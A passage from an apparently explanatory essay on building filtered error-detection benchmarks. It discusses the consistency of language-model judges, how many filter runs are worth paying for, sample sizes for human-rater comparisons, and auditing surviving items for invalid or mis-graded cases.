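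Running the detector at temperature zero can make chance look like lasting difficulty. When two words are almost equally likely, the detector tends to pick the same one each time, so the two runs agree more often. This raises the estimated share of hardness that is real, although the errors are no harder to find. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes a similar problem with judges. A judge that always chose the first of two answers would agree with itself perfectly, and agreement between runs can exceed 0.95 in a judge with a severe bias of this kind.

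A better approach is to filter and retest at the temperature people will use in practice, then repeat the test with several wordings of the same instruction. If the detector misses an error under every wording, the miss is unlikely to depend on any one phrasing.

### How consistent language-model judges are

Recent studies of judges suggest what two runs might show, although searching for unknown flaws may be noisier.

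Consistency varies with the material. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran each judge three times and measured how well it agreed with itself, on a scale where zero is chance and one is perfect. Qwen 3, the most consistent judge, scored close to 0.8 on SummaC, where the task is to check summaries against their sources. It scored only 0.563 on MT-Bench, a test of chat answers, where it gave the same judgement all three times in 61.3% of cases. Checking a summary is closer to error detection, so the SummaC figure is probably the better guide.

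A few items often account for most of the noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the two judges departed from their usual choice about 14% of the time, but on the median question the rate was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. A majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs. The test was demanding because the paired answers were close in quality.

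*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found, as Yorke had, that verdicts change mostly in borderline cases. One of its judges, Jev, gives a probability that an answer meets a criterion, and its verdict changed only where that probability averaged between 0.4 and 0.6. If a detector reports a probability, keeping it lets the designer identify the misses most likely to reverse.

Agreement rates are not directly comparable with the correlation that determines the real share. Another judge in that study, Luna, gave the same verdict twice on 71 of 82 items, or 86.6%. The correlation is

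1 − (share of verdicts that changed) / [2m(1 − m)]

If Luna's verdicts were evenly split between yes and no, the correlation between two of its runs would be about 0.73. If 80% were yes, the correlation would be 0.58, because the runs would agree by chance more often.

Average scores can also be stable when individual verdicts are not. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector uses of AI, ran GPT-4o mini as a judge ten times on 200 items per task. The 95% intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, although that was still about the size of the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking. A filter acts on each verdict separately, so changes that cancel out in the average can still change which errors stay.

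### How many filter runs are worth paying for

The value of another filter run depends on how consistent the detector is. The table shows the share of the apparent drop that is real, calculated with the Beta formula, if the designer keeps only errors the detector misses every time. The first column is for the invented pool, the second is for the median that Zhou and colleagues found for programming problems, and the third is for the most consistent judge Zhang and Martinez tested.

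| Straight misses required | Correlation 0.37 | Correlation 0.74 | Correlation 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 74% | 93% |
| 2 | 54% | 85% | 96% |
| 3 | 64% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 75% | 93% | 99% |

The second and third runs are probably worthwhile with a noisy detector. But a second run of the most consistent detector adds only three points, so the money would be better spent on a retest or on checking the survivors.

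Each extra filter run has to cover only the errors that survived the one before, so three rounds in the invented pool take about 169 attempts instead of 300. Writing enough errors may be a bigger burden than the extra runs. To get 100 survivors, a designer would have to plant about 240 errors for a filter with one run, but about 510 for one that requires three straight misses.

A filtered set needs a retest however many filter runs it has passed. Users learn more from a set that passed one run and has a published retest rate of 37% than from a set that passed three runs but has no retest, because the filter guarantees a rate of zero on its own runs.

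### Testing other detectors and people

To measure carry-over, the designer needs detectors that had no part in writing, rewriting, screening or filtering the errors, including some from other model families. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses a similar design to study judges, with eight from the Qwen3 and MiniMax families and two from other families as references. Since Kohli found that mistakes overlap almost as much between models from different companies as between models from the same company, the designer should also measure how often each detector and the filter miss the same errors in the unfiltered pool.

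Some of the detectors should be stronger than the filter. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) examined ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that the model ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images did little better than guessing on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. If a designer had tested only the weaker models, the photographs would have looked hard for every model.

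Such difficulty can also disappear quickly. Taori and colleagues cite Swag, a filtered test of common sense. When it was published, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model called BERT scored 86%. A claim that an error set is hard for AI systems should therefore name the systems tested and the date.

The basic experiment with human raters compares their catch rates on a sample of filtered errors and a sample from the unfiltered pool. Each rater should see errors from both samples in mixed order, without knowing which is which, so that differences in skill affect both samples equally. The mix should also include some unaltered documents to show whether a rater with a high catch rate is simply flagging everything.

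Suppose people catch about half of the unfiltered errors, and the correlation between two people's results on the same error is 0.3. An 80% chance of detecting a ten-point fall at the 5% significance level then requires about 392 × (0.3 + 0.7/r) errors in each group, where r is the number of raters per error.

| Raters per error | Errors in each group | Total readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 390 | About 780 |
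| 3 | About 210 | About 1,260 |
| 5 | About 170 | About 1,700 |

Using one rater per error requires the fewest readings, but using three nearly halves the number of errors needed, which helps because valid hard errors are often scarce. Having several raters also helps distinguish errors that are hard for people in general from those that one person happened to miss. If each reading took 50 minutes, the median for OpenAI's reviewers, the design with three raters would take about 1,050 hours.

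A designer who has kept the discarded errors can do this with much less work by comparing the survivors, which the detector missed, with the errors it caught. The unfiltered pool contains both kinds, so the difference between the pool and the survivors is smaller. If the detector catches 58% of the pool, a ten-point difference between the pool and the survivors corresponds to about 17 points between the caught errors and the survivors. With three raters, about 70 errors in each group would then be enough, which reduces the work to 420 readings, or 350 hours.

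Even so, the estimate of carry-over would be rough. If people's catch rate fell by ten points from the pool to the survivors and the detector's lasting drop was 21 points, the carry-over would be about 47%. The 95% interval would run from roughly 14% to 80%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the detector's drop. That would show that some of the difficulty is shared with people, but not how much.

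### Auditing the survivors

None of these measurements can distinguish a very hard error from an invalid item, and filtering raises the share of invalid items. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for models to fix, shows how large that share can become when problems are selected for difficulty. The company examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

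Statistics can help decide which items to check first. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the assumption behind any average score, that all the questions measure the same ability. If so, models that do well overall should also tend to do better on each question. Their method flags questions on which this pattern is weak or reversed. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks and found that 84% of them were flawed in the worst benchmark.

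Many of the flaws were in the grading. In one arithmetic question, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the question gave prices with two decimal places. A scorer for planted errors can fail in the same way if it recognises only one description of an error.

The method is harder to apply to a filtered error set. It needs results from many models, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations. It also cannot flag an error that every model misses, because there is no pattern to compare with the models' overall ability. Such errors are among the most likely to be invalid, so people have to check all of them.

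The method can also flag valid errors. If strong models share a blind spot, weaker models may catch an error that the strong ones miss, which looks the same as a faulty item. Deleting every flagged error would remove some of the detector-specific hardness that the other tests are meant to measure, so a designer should inspect each one before deciding whether to remove it.

Two people who know the subject should separately inspect the altered text and the record of what changed. They should decide whether the change is an error and whether a reader could find it from the material shown. They should ignore how easy it is to find, or the audit could hide how hard the errors are for people to find, as the inspection of LLMBar may have done. If they disagree, a third person can decide, and the designer should publish how many items were removed and why.

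If there are too many survivors to check them all, the auditors can estimate the invalid share from a random sample. Even finding no invalid items among 60 is consistent with a true share of about 6%. The auditors should also check a sample of the discarded errors, so that the designer can estimate the catch rates for valid errors in the pool as well as among the survivors. Correcting only the survivors would make the filtered set look easier relative to the pool than it is.
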